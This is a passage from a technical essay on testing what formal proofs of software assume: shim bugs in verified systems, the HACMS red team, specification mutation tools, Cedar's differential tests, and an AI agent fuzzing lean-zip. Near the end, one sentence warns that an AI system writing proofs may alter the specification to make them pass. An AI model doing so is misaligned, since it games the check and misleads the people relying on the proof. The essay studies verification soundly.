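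Kobeissi also found these types in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon's projects state that verification covers only portions of their libraries, run the proofs on every code change, and keep machine-readable records of what they have verified on which platforms. Kobeissi recommends that other projects do the same. He also wants projects to flag slow proofs instead of skipping them, and to use proof procedures that fail when full checking is off.

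### Challengers from outside

Audits like this one are a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend a "dialectical method", in which challengers have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developers' reasoning, and they want some challengers to come from outside the company.

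A challenger to the write gate's case would ask how a request could change a file outside `/work` while A1 to A5 all hold. A nightly job that copies everything in `/work` into the configuration folder would allow this. A request could write a file in `/work`, and the job would copy it into the machine's configuration, even though the gate works correctly and the operating system matches the model. Checking the five assumptions one by one would not reveal this problem.

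The libcrux case shows what outsiders can find, though Barrett and colleagues do not measure how much more they find. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen would be interested to hear of bugs that verification should have caught, and within days Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults it had found. Symbolic Software had a motive to read the specifications closely but also a motive to exaggerate, so somebody has to check a challenger's findings too. Challengers also need a way to report what they find. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen had earlier blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. The developers of mlkem-native, another implementation of ML-KEM, ask readers to report soundness risks missing from their published list.

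### The assumption that nobody wrote down

A proof can fail to apply because of an assumption missing from the project's list, however carefully the project tests that list. A well-tested list may even make this worse by discouraging people from looking for missing assumptions.

The stack overflow in Verdi is a good example. When a server that has fallen behind tries to catch up, the leading server runs a function that collects the log entries the other one is missing. In the code Fonseca and colleagues print, the function takes one missing entry, calls itself to process the rest of the log, and puts the entry in front of the result. Each call uses stack memory while it waits for the next one to finish, so a backlog of more than 500,000 entries crashed the leading server. The recovering server could then crash the others one by one.

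In Rocq, this is a mathematical function, which uses no memory. The theorem about it is true, and its proof needs no axiom or hypothesis about the size of the stack, so `Print Assumptions` would not have revealed the problem. The assumption arises only when Rocq translates the function into OCaml and the program runs on a machine with finite memory. Few testers who read a general entry such as "the runtime system works" would think to let a server fall half a million requests behind, even though that entry arguably covers the assumption.

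The best reply to this objection is to test the whole running system without consulting the list. Such a test checks the outcome, so it can expose a fault whatever assumption caused it. Fonseca and colleagues encountered the crash before tracing it to the function. For the write gate, a tester could record every file outside `/work`, run the machine for a week with heavy traffic and a nearly full disk, and check what has changed. This test would reveal the nightly copying job after the first night.

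But a test has to reach the conditions that cause the failure. In Verdi, two simpler bugs caused trouble first, when a server was about 200 or 2,500 requests behind, and the stack overflow appeared only after both were fixed. It was also the only one of the eleven shim bugs that the researchers' testing toolkit could not detect. They suggest monitoring how much memory verified components use and comparing it with the expected amount. A tester could then see stack use growing with the backlog long before the server crashed. However, somebody who decides to monitor stack memory has already come close to identifying the assumption.

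For a test to expose a false assumption, the failure must also be visible. In late 2012, the seL4 team completed a proof that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs. The team warned that the proof might miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads, for example in a faulty port to a new processor. Within a month, as Murray and van Oorschot recount, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The hardware model left out a small piece of state used to coordinate access to memory. The kernel did not clear this state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. Nothing crashed and no program gave a wrong answer, so an ordinary test of the whole system would have passed.

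The seL4 researchers responded with another proof. They used a more detailed model of the ARM instruction set, which its developers had compared extensively with real processors, to look for any other state that the kernel needed to clear. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of omissions without relying on tests to reveal them, but only for state that the detailed model contains.

Even an experienced team can't list an assumption that nobody has had reason to doubt. People who write formal models commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer attacks showed that on some hardware, repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Once somebody has discovered such a failure, the team can add the violated assumption to the list. For Verdi, the team would list the assumption that the stack is large enough for the longest backlog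 the servers may accumulate, and a tester can check this by creating a backlog of that length.

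## How is the unverified code around a proof tested?

Once the owner of the write gate has listed what the proof assumes about the shim, each entry on the list can become a test. Fonseca and colleagues did this for the systems they had studied, in a toolkit called PK. They test a shim by replacing the verified component with a small test program and making the operating system and the network misbehave.

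### Testing a shim without the verified code

The tester first writes each assumption about the shim as a property that a program can check. For Verdi, Fonseca and colleagues chose three: messages between servers arrive intact, messages between clients and servers arrive intact, and the log of past operations is intact when a server recovers from a crash. The write gate's shim would need properties like these:

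- The gate receives exactly the path that the client sent.
- The operating system receives exactly the path that the gate approved.
- If the gate refuses a request or returns an error, nothing reaches the disk.

Next, the tester links a test program to the shim in place of the verified component. Fonseca and colleagues wrote three such programs for Verdi, one per property. For the write gate, one program could refuse every request, so that any write would indicate an error in the shim. Another could approve every request and record the paths it receives. The tester would then compare what the client sent, what the test program received and what the operating system was asked to open.

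A stand-in can also return results that the real component rarely returns. One that returned an error on every tenth call would have exposed libcrux's faulty decryption wrapper within seconds, without anyone having to construct a tampered message.

The third step is to cause faults in the shim's environment. PK uses LD_PRELOAD, a Linux feature that lets a tester's code intercept the calls a program makes to system libraries. The fuzzer repeats and reorders the shim's packets, cuts its disk writes short and makes some of its system calls fail, all without changing the shim.

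The fuzzer has to stay within the rules of the environment. UDP may repeat packets, so a shim that uses UDP has to handle repeats. TCP, the protocol for reliable connections, delivers bytes in order. If the fuzzer shuffled the bytes of a TCP connection, almost any shim would fail, but the failure would not be evidence of a bug because a working operating system never delivers those bytes out of order. A fuzzer that leaves out behavior the rules allow misses real bugs.

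Finally, the tester sets time limits, because a test that only compares answers would wait forever for a server that hangs. Fonseca and colleagues also tested for hanging, although no theorem about Verdi or Chapar rules out hanging.

A shim has to withstand awkward requests from clients as well as misbehaviour from the layers below it. Chapar used a library function that packs a message and sends it. If the message was too big for one UDP packet, sending failed, but the first part of the message stayed in an internal buffer and could end up in the next message. This could produce a correctly formatted packet with contents that no client had sent. Verdi had a simpler fault. It separated commands by spaces and line breaks but did not mark the ones that occurred inside a value, so a client could hide a second command in the argument of the first. Shuffling packets would not reveal that bug.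 The test programs also have to send very long values and values full of punctuation.

### A partial read and a repeated packet

Two of the bugs show how these steps work in practice.

Verdi's clients sent their requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes without marking where one message ends. The shim read the stream with the system call `recv`, which may return any part of what the client sent, but the shim assumed that each call returned a whole request. If a client sends a 900-byte request and the first call returns 600 bytes, the shim tries to decode those 600 bytes as a complete request, the decoder raises an exception, and the server crashes.

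Ordinary testing can easily miss this bug, because short requests on a fast local network nearly always arrive in one piece. A tester can intercept `recv` and make it return a few bytes at a time, which `recv` is allowed to do, and the server then crashes on the first request. The fix is to buffer the bytes until the whole request has arrived.

The repeated packet in Chapar is harder to notice because nothing crashes. Each update that a Chapar server sends carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and the receiving server applies it only after applying those. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a test with three clients, each on a different server:

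1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first update a second time.
4. Client C reads "Reply" from `key-effect` and then "NA" from `key`.

In step 3, the server checks whether it has applied everything the old update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again and overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C now sees a reply but not the request it answers, which violates causal consistency.

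Random testing of the whole system might take a long time to find this sequence. The repeat has to arrive after A's second update and before C reads, and somebody has to check the reads for causal order. Testing the shim directly is much easier. The shim should pass on each update at most once, so the test program sends numbered updates, the fuzzer repeats a packet, and the test fails if any number arrives twice. The tester doesn't need to know what causal consistency is. This is probably the best argument for testing an assumption directly when somebody has written it down.

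### Thirteen of the sixteen bugs

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs in the study, including ten of the eleven in shims. However, Fonseca and colleagues built it from those same bugs, so the score does not measure how many unknown bugs PK would find in another system. They expect the toolkit to generalise but report no trial on a fourth system. Such a trial would take some work, because each system in the study had a custom-built shim and a new system would need its own test programs.

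PK misses one shim bug, the stack overflow in Verdi. PK's test programs never call the function that overflowed because it belongs to the verified code, which they leave out. Anyone who tests a shim in isolation therefore also has to run the assembled system under heavy load.

### Power cuts in a verified file system

Tests of an assembled system can also find shim bugs, particularly if they focus on the property that the developers proved. FSCQ is a file system whose proof covers what happens to files when the machine crashes. Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) simulated power cuts on it and found that it could lose data, as they report in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*.

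File systems keep recent changes in memory and write them to disk later. A program that needs its data to survive a crash calls a function such as `fsync` or `fdatasync` to force the changes onto the disk. Mohan and colleagues studied 26 crash bugs that users of Linux file systems had reported over five years. In every case the crash came right after such a call, and 24 of the bugs needed no more than three operations on a new, empty file system, so a systematic search was feasible. Their tool ACE generates every sequence of operations within chosen limits. Another tool, CrashMonkey, runs each sequence and records what reaches the disk. It then reconstructs the disk's state just after the forced write, lets the file system recover, and checks whether the saved files are still there.

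POSIX, the standard that Linux file systems nominally follow, is so vague that `fsync` may leave data unsaved without violating it, so a missing file would not count as a bug. Mohan and colleagues therefore asked the developers of each file system which guarantees they meant to provide, and tested those.

In two days on 65 machines, the tools reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs. As with PK, this is weak evidence, because Mohan and colleagues had set the limits of the search by studying those same bugs. The ten new bugs that the tools found in two widely used Linux file systems are much better evidence. Seven of them had existed since 2014. Mohan and colleagues estimated that renting the computers would have cost about $860 per file system.

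The researchers tested FSCQ with only the smallest set of sequences, 300 with one main operation each, and found a bug. After a simulated crash, a file had lost data that the program had saved with `fdatasync`. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C, and the developers fixed it. CrashMonkey takes about 4.6 seconds per sequence, so one computer could have run all 300 in roughly 23 minutes. The researchers ran the same sequences on Yxv6, another verified file system, and report no bug there, but such a short search gives little reason for confidence.

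*Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT CSAIL course notes, mentions further shim bugs in FSCQ's Haskell code. Some involved the shim's interaction with FUSE, the Linux interface that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. In another case, the shim called the wrong one of the functions generated from the proof. The notes recommend placing the boundary of the proof at a narrow interface with simple assumptions, and testing what happens when resources run out. ACE would not help with that testing, because its limits exclude bugs that need a long series of operations or a full disk.

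CrashMonkey treats the file system as a black box, so unlike PK, it doesn't need a list of the proof's assumptions or a stand-in for the verified part. But when a file disappears, someone still has to find the cause. With PK, a failure immediately points to a particular assumption, provided that assumption was on the list.

### An AI agent tests lean-zip

In April 2026, a programmer gave most of this work to an AI agent. The target was lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written and proved it. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data.

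kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. Its author removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then had a weekend to look for faults. It identified six ways to get data into the program, such as opening a ZIP archive or decompressing a single file, and ran 16 fuzzers on them. It also built versions of the program with extra checks for memory errors, ran tools that search source code for suspicious patterns, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities.

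The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory fault in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory, where the 24 are for a header. It does the sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero at 2^64. A ZIP file can claim that its contents take up 2^64 − 1 bytes, and then the sum is

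24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the processor stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte file is enough to trigger this overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was pending when the post was last updated.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, the code that reads the headers of a ZIP file. If a header gives a size of several exabytes, the parser tries to allocate that much memory and the program crashes. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the size of the file. kirancodes.me describes the stripped program as purely verified code, but also reports that the archive parser never had any theorems. This was therefore a shim bug in a project known as verified from end to end.

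Both malicious files got through because the parser passed on the claimed size without checking it. One comparison in the parser would have stopped both, but the runtime would have remained unsafe for other Lean programs.

The absence of memory faults in the verified code over 106 million runs is less impressive than it sounds, because Lean itself prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. Claude's checks could detect crashes and memory errors, but not incorrect output from decompression, which is the error that the theorem rules out. kirancodes.me reports no comparable run on the ordinary C version of zlib, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the proofs.

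Hiding the theorems from Claude was a sensible precaution, but it also withheld useful information. Anyone with the full source could have seen that the archive parser had no theorems and started there. The experiment shows what an agent can find without a list of assumptions. An agent with such a list would probably have reached the parser sooner.

### The HACMS attackers

The most thorough publicly described attack on verified systems was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Several teams used formal methods to rebuild the software of drones, helicopters and ground vehicles. A separate Red Team tried to break into the vehicles before the work began and after each of its three phases. Draper Laboratory led the Red Team with the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University.

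The attackers had far more information than most real attackers would. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers knew the complete design, had all the source code and were given six weeks for an assessment. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) adds that the attackers had the models, the results of the formal analysis and the compiled programs. Physical attacks were out of scope, and everyone assumed that the hardware was correct.

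The two accounts describe a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot:

| Stage | Where the attackers started | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Outside the vehicle | Took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Outside the vehicle | Could not break in |
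| Phase 2, both aircraft | Outside, then with administrator rights in the Linux partition | Could not break in from outside; destroyed the camera software but did not get out of the partition |
| Final helicopter flight | A malicious USB device, and simulated malware in the camera software | Neither attack achieved its aim |

In Phase 2, the aircraft's mission computer ran seL4, which divided it into partitions. One held the critical code, and another held Linux with the camera software, which nobody had verified. The Red Team received administrator rights in the Linux partition and could run any program there. During one quadcopter flight, they wrecked the camera software, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

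This test is harsher than PK's because the HACMS attackers could make the Linux partition do anything that software can do, whereas the PK fuzzer imitates an operating system that follows its own rules. The test also covered more than the seL4 proof. seL4 keeps partitions apart only as its configuration specifies, so a mistake in the configuration could let an attacker out without contradicting any theorem. For these aircraft, a tool generated the configuration and much of the connecting code from a model of the system, and Cofer and colleagues state that most of that tool was not formally verified. The attackers were skilled and had the source code, so their failure to get out of the partition in six weeks is evidence that the configuration kept it isolated, which nobody had proved.

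### What the attackers still found

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, states that in the final phase the attackers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components. But the finished vehicles still had weaknesses, which Draper Laboratory groups into three kinds.

Some weaknesses were in specifications. One aircraft could leave the area that its software was meant to keep it in. An attacker could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle slows down. Other weaknesses were in communications. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the Red Team found a corresponding one in the final versions. This was largely expected, because the programme had decided early on to leave most of communications security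 out of scope. The third kind arose when non-experts used the verification tools and believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

The other accounts leave most of this out. DARPA's *HACMS*, the agency's summary for the public, mentions none of these weaknesses and states that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". Cofer and colleagues, who built the aircraft software, quote the most favourable paragraph of the Red Team's conclusion and write that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with an aircraft that could leave its permitted area, unless a wrong specification doesn't count as a vulnerability. The Red Team's report deserves more weight because the Red Team had not built the software it was judging.

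In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON and invited participants to attack it. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they failed. The announcement omits the number of attackers and the hours they spent, so it adds little to the earlier six-week assessments.

### What attackers add to automated tests

An automated test checks properties that somebody has already thought of. An attacker may reach their goal without violating any of those properties.

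An early version of the quadcopter's communication software was vulnerable to a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Draper Laboratory reports that people found this weakness while studying the software to build a formal model of it. The team later showed that its automatic tools could find the attack too, both in a handwritten model and in one extracted from the program's C code.

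A proof about message formats does not rule out replays. The developers had proved that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or unauthenticated. A recorded command is well formed and validly authenticated, so the quadcopter could accept it a second time without contradicting the theorem. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes the quadcopter's software, whose guarantee covered only the effects of malformed messages, and describes a type of attack that threatens the HACMS approach.

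A replay is much like the repeated packet in Chapar, except that someone causes it on purpose. PK's fuzzer can already repeat packets. A similar test could have caught the replay attack automatically if it had also checked that each command takes effect at most once, but the difficult part was realising that this property mattered.

Human attackers also use information that is not in the code. According to Draper Laboratory, they begin their search where the developers probably ran into problems or may have made compromises to meet a deadline. Then they look at how the parts of the system interact. The collision attack on the ground vehicle required somebody to think about software, brakes and obstacles together.

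In the lean-zip experiment, Claude did much of the preparation that a security specialist would otherwise have done, and it knew which faults had affected zlib in the past. But both faults it found showed up as crashes, which a fuzzer recognises without help. The experiment did not test whether an agent would notice that a specification is wrong or that a replayed command is dangerous, because Claude had no specification to question.

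The owner of the write gate could combine these approaches. Automated tests would check the three shim properties after every code change. From time to time, a person or an AI agent would receive the source code, the list A1 to A5 and the goal of changing any file outside `/work`. As in HACMS, the attacker would first work from outside, able only to send requests, and later from an ordinary user account on the same machine. An independent record of the files outside `/work` would show whether the attack had succeeded. The owner can't hire attackers for every new version, so each successful attack should become another automated test.

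## How can testing show that a specification is wrong?

Tests of the shim can show that the path reaching the disk is the one the gate approved. Whether the gate should have approved that path depends on A1, the definition of "inside", which the proof check assumes is correct.

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues describe how many newcomers to verification wrongly specify sorting by requiring only that each number in the output is no larger than the next. This specification is too weak because it allows wrong behaviour, such as always returning an empty list. It should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring the output to equal the input instead would make the specification too strong, because no program could meet it for an unsorted list.

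Developers usually notice when a requirement on the output is too strong, because they can't complete the proof. A requirement that is too weak makes the proof easier, so somebody has to look for it.

### Breaking the code on purpose

In negative testing, the tester changes verified code so that it misbehaves and then runs the proof check again. If the check still passes, the specification does not rule out the misbehaviour.

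The seven-line patch that disabled IronFleet's handling of repeated requests was a negative test, and the patched code still verified. The gap this exposed in the specification matters because a client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the network may also repeat a packet. If the request is to add one to a counter, carrying it out twice gives a wrong total.

The developers' definition of consistency did not include exactly-once behaviour, and they also answered that the application running on the servers could filter out repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect the library to do this and would compute wrong results if it did not. They added that the gap was not obvious to them at first.

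The negative test shows that the specification allows repeats. It can't settle the dispute over whether the specification should allow them, because that depends on what users need. The developers' theorem is true under their definition, but a user who assumed the more common definition would have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

The PK toolkit automates the search for such patches. It makes three kinds of change to the source code:

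- It changes the value of part of a condition.
- It prevents an update to a data structure.
- It comments out a whole statement.

The developer chooses which functions to test and how many changes PK may make in each. PK then randomly picks which changes to make and where. For three IronFleet functions, it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate detection without breaking the proof. The search can take this long because IronFleet has two descriptions of its behaviour, a protocol and an implementation, and a change has to match in both. The researchers knew which functions to target, so finding an unknown gap would probably take longer.

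Negative testing would work for the write gate if its code did more than its specification required. Suppose the code follows every link before deciding, while the specification refers only to the text of the path. A tester could delete the step that follows links and see that the proof check still passes. But if the code ignores links too, there is no step to delete, and negative testing reveals nothing.

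### Which surviving changes matter?

Some changes pass the proof check because they don't affect what the program does. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) present a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to programs in Dafny, the language in which most of IronFleet is written. They applied it to 794 real programs and found five weak specifications by examining some of the changes that passed by hand.

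*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that examination. The tool runs the original and the changed program on the same generated inputs and looks for an input that gives different outputs. One of the programs tested calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the result not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

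Of 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak in this sense. Most of the 3,910 come from a benchmark whose makers had asked an AI model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem, so the result does not estimate how many specifications in use are weak. A smaller benchmark is more informative. Human annotators had labelled 185 of its specifications as strong, but 19 of these, about a tenth, allow different outputs for the same input.

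The tool can also prove that a specification allows only one output per input, but Silva and colleagues point out that this output may be wrong. Many specifications deliberately allow more than one output. For example, the write gate's theorem allows the gate to refuse any request, so the tool would classify that specification as weak even if its definition of "inside" were perfect.

IronSpec tests a specification by changing it. For example, it might replace "no larger than" with "smaller than". If the original code also meets the stricter specification, somebody has to decide whether the original specification was meant to allow the extra behaviour. In tests on real systems and small examples, the code still met the specification after 61 of the changes, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of these to be false alarms.

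IronSpec also includes a simple check that reports any output a specification does not constrain. Together with the small proofs described below, these methods revealed ten specification faults in six verified systems. For example, the specification of an Amazon encryption library allowed the encryption function to return a single zero byte for any message.

### Proving what should follow

Testers can also examine a specification by proving things about it, without touching the code. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter application, then proved that the counter could hold any value after a single operation. This confirmed the gap in the specification.

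Goldweber and colleagues do the same with concrete examples. For the weak sorting specification, a tester might try to prove that it rejects [42, 500] as the result of sorting [42, 1, 500]. Dafny fails to prove this, but that may only be because the solver needs more help. The tester therefore tries to prove the opposite, that the specification accepts [42, 500]. Dafny succeeds, which shows that the specification is wrong. The researchers wrote 70 of these small proofs for their own examples. Only 21 needed extra proof steps, averaging fewer than two lines each.

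The method found a more serious problem in the specification of QBFT, a blockchain protocol that should stay safe even if some participants cheat. The specification's model of cheating wrongly prevented cheats from copying signatures out of some messages they had received, and wrongly allowed them to include honest participants' signatures that they had never received. These mistakes hid each other, and the safety proof passed. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the unjustified restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed a violation of the safety property. QBFT's authors confirmed the violation. Restricting an attacker too much makes the proof easier, so attempting the proof does not expose the mistake, as it would if the specification required too much of the output.

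Properties to prove can also come from a published standard. *Scaling Verification* describes proofs that the formal specifications have properties mentioned in the cryptographic standards, for instance that the tables of constants are correct and that decryption reverses encryption. No single property is enough, since decryption would reverse encryption even in a cipher that left every message unchanged.

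### Checks that can never fail

A check may pass only because it tests nothing. Chapar came with an example program to show that its servers preserve causal consistency. One client stores a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if the text is "Uploaded", reads the photo. If the photo is missing, the second client has seen an effect without its cause, and the program should report a fault.

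The program reported a fault if the post was empty, when it should have checked the photo. It had already established that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. The fix was to replace `post` with `photo`. No other assertion in the program tested causal consistency, so a successful verification was no evidence of it. A tester could have discovered this by making the server return an empty photo and checking whether the program reported a fault.

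A whole theorem can be empty too, if its assumptions contradict each other. Silva and colleagues test for this by adding `assert false` to the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions are contradictory. If Dafny can't, they are probably consistent, but the solver may have missed a contradiction. A safer test for the write gate would be to construct one file system and one request that satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

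Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a flaw in a deployed, verified smart contract that let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, which manual inspection had missed.

### Running the specification

Testers can run a specification that is written as a program. *Scaling Verification* tests its Lean specifications, which run slowly, on official test vectors (inputs with published correct outputs) to catch misreadings of the standard. Such a test would almost certainly have exposed the missing encryption step in libcrux's specification, because the specification would have produced the wrong ciphertexts.

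Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application, relies more heavily on executable specifications. Its authorizer allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Its validator checks rules in advance so that they cannot cause certain errors when someone makes a request.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote each of these parts twice. The specification is a Lean model of 1,673 lines, and the team proved seven properties of it, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Customers use a separate Rust version of nearly 16,000 lines, which has no proof. The team compares the two versions by differential testing, in which a fuzzer generates rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference in their answers. Each test runs for six hours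 a day, and most generate millions of inputs.

The team also tested properties of the Rust code directly, partly because some components, such as the parser, had no model. By early 2024 they had found 25 bugs:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the validator's model | 4 |
| Differential tests of the authorizer | 6 |
| Differential tests of the validator | 4 |
| Tests that a printed or formatted rule reads back unchanged | 8 |
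| Tests that rules accepted by the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

When the model and the Rust code disagree, either can be wrong. In one of the ten differences, the model was wrong because it rejected the valid internet address "::". In others, the Rust code was wrong. In a few, neither was clearly wrong. For example, the two measured the length of a text differently because nobody had decided whether length meant bytes or characters. The team eventually removed the feature because they thought it would confuse users. SoS-VO's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, a talk about an earlier version with a model in Dafny, adds that the developers sometimes treated the Rust code as the specification and used it to check the model before attempting any proofs.

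While trying to prove that the validator always finishes, the team found that on certain inputs it never does. The tests had missed this bug because random tests were extremely unlikely to generate such an input. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine missed bugs in all. Three needed inputs that the fuzzer was unlikely to produce, three needed malformed inputs that it did not systematically generate, and three were in functions that the tests never called.

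Code coverage did not reliably reveal these gaps. One generator's inputs reached every line of the code under test, but many of them exercised only error handling. In another generator, more than a third of the conditions were simply "true" or "false". The team added a generator that produced more varied expressions.

According to the software foundation CNCF, Cedar's developers still test the Rust code against the formal specification. They also require a proof of each analysis for newer tools that analyse rules by translating them into logical formulas. Torlak (2026) explains in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the translation are hard to catch through testing alone.

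### Tests that share the specification's mistake

An executable specification can also supply the expected answers for tests of the code. These tests can show where the code departs from the specification, but any mistake in the specification carries over into the expected answers, as with the oracle that classifies `/work/notes/hosts` by its first letters.

In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) show both how well specification tests can work and how this problem makes them fail. Each test pairs an input with its intended output. The specification must allow the input, accept the intended output, and reject every other output that a random search tries. They first tested specifications from two published benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own test cases. In VERINA, the search found 13 problems among 189 specifications in nine minutes,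 and an AI prover later helped raise the total to 16. In CLEVER, it found 18 problems among 161, including one in a program rather than a specification.

They also had an AI model write new specifications together with test cases. Three wrong specifications passed the tests even though they placed unjustified limits on the output, because every expected output happened to fall within those limits. More random searching around the same test cases would not have helped.

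Tests can reveal an error in a specification if their expected answers come from another source. For cryptography, official test vectors are a good source. For the write gate, the tester can check which file on the disk changed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that a specification's tests come from developers who did not write it. Comparing Cedar's two versions offers some of this protection, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding that went into both.

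When an AI system writes the proofs, testers should also repeat their tests on the final specification, because the system may have changed it, as *FVSpec* (2026) warns.

### Requirements that nobody thought of

None of these techniques can find a requirement that is missing from everything the tester compares. Negative testing found the gap in IronFleet because the code already ignored repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues could prove the absurd result about the counter because they knew what a counter should do.

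Sometimes a formal specification omits a requirement that is written down elsewhere. Lim, of the testing company Antithesis, points out that the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, does not cover how one server installs a snapshot of another's state. Raft's original paper does describe this step, including when the receiving server should discard its old log. Antithesis found that HashiCorp Raft, a widely used unverified implementation, did not follow this rule, so a server could keep installing snapshots forever. The test that found the bug was not specific to snapshots. It disrupted the network, then ended the disruption and checked whether all the servers eventually reached the same state. Carefully comparing the formal specification with the paper would also have revealed the gap.

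In other cases there is no document to consult. Suppose the write gate's developers have corrected the definition of "inside", and the specification, the code and the tests now all follow links to their destination. On many systems a file can also have two names, known as hard links, one inside `/work` and one in the configuration folder. A hard link has no destination to follow, so the gate approves a write to the name inside `/work`, and the write changes the configuration file. Every differential test would pass. The independent record of files outside `/work` would show the change, but only if the test machine contained such a file and a request happened to write to it.

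## How are models of hardware and surroundings checked against reality?

Assumptions A3 and A5 are about things the write gate's developers did not build. The proof contains a model of the file system and relies on documentation for the processor, and either could be wrong about the owner's machine. The most direct check is to give the model and the real system the same input and compare the results. Cryspen did this for part of Rust's standard library.

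### A shift by sixteen bytes

Many processors have instructions that work on several numbers at once. Rust programs use them through functions in the standard library. Cryptographic libraries such as libcrux depend on these functions for speed, so a proof about such a library needs a model of what each function does. *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library* (Bhargavan, Buyse and Mishra, 2025) describes how Cryspen wrote and tested these models.

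Their example is `_mm256_bsrli_epi128`, which treats 32 bytes of data as two lanes of 16 bytes. It shifts each lane right by a given number of bytes and fills the gap with zeroes. The pseudocode in Intel's documentation takes the lowest eight bits of the shift amount, replaces any value above 15 with 16, and shifts. A shift by 16 bytes sets the whole lane to zero. The team's model was a translation of these steps into a few lines of ordinary Rust.

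The library's own version was more complicated, presumably to make it faster. The team ran both versions with every shift amount from 0 to 256 and 100 random values for the data. They agreed for amounts up to 15. Above that, the library used the remainder after division by 16:

| Shift amount | Intel's documentation | Rust's library before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shift by 3 bytes | Shift by 3 bytes |
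| 16 | All zeroes | Data unchanged |
| 17 | All zeroes | Shift by 1 byte |
| 35 | All zeroes | Shift by 3 bytes |

The library was wrong for 240 of the 256 possible shift amounts. The bug probably survived because programmers rarely want to shift a 16-byte lane by 16 bytes or more. Testing every shift amount would expose the bug, which tests based on typical use could easily miss.

As with Cedar, a mismatch alone doesn't show which side is wrong. Bhargavan reported this one to Rust's developers in *Bug in implementation of _mm256_bsrli_epi128*, pointing out that the C compiler clang also returns zeroes, and they accepted the fix. In total, the team modelled 384 functions for x86 processors and 181 for Arm, and found bugs in two library functions. Bhargavan and colleagues write that the tests often exposed mistakes in the models instead, where the team had misread the manufacturer's documentation.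 They don't say how many. These mistakes matter more to a proof than the library bugs do, because software proved correct with a wrong model of the shift could fail on a processor that works correctly.

For some functions, it would have been quicker to copy the library's code and use it as the model. But a copy of the faulty shift would have matched the original on every input, so comparing the two would not have revealed the fault. The team copied only thin wrappers around other functions. Such comparisons also cover only the code that the test machine runs. The faulty SHA-3 substitute in libcrux went unnoticed because Bhargavan's test machines never ran it.

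### Instruction models on real chips

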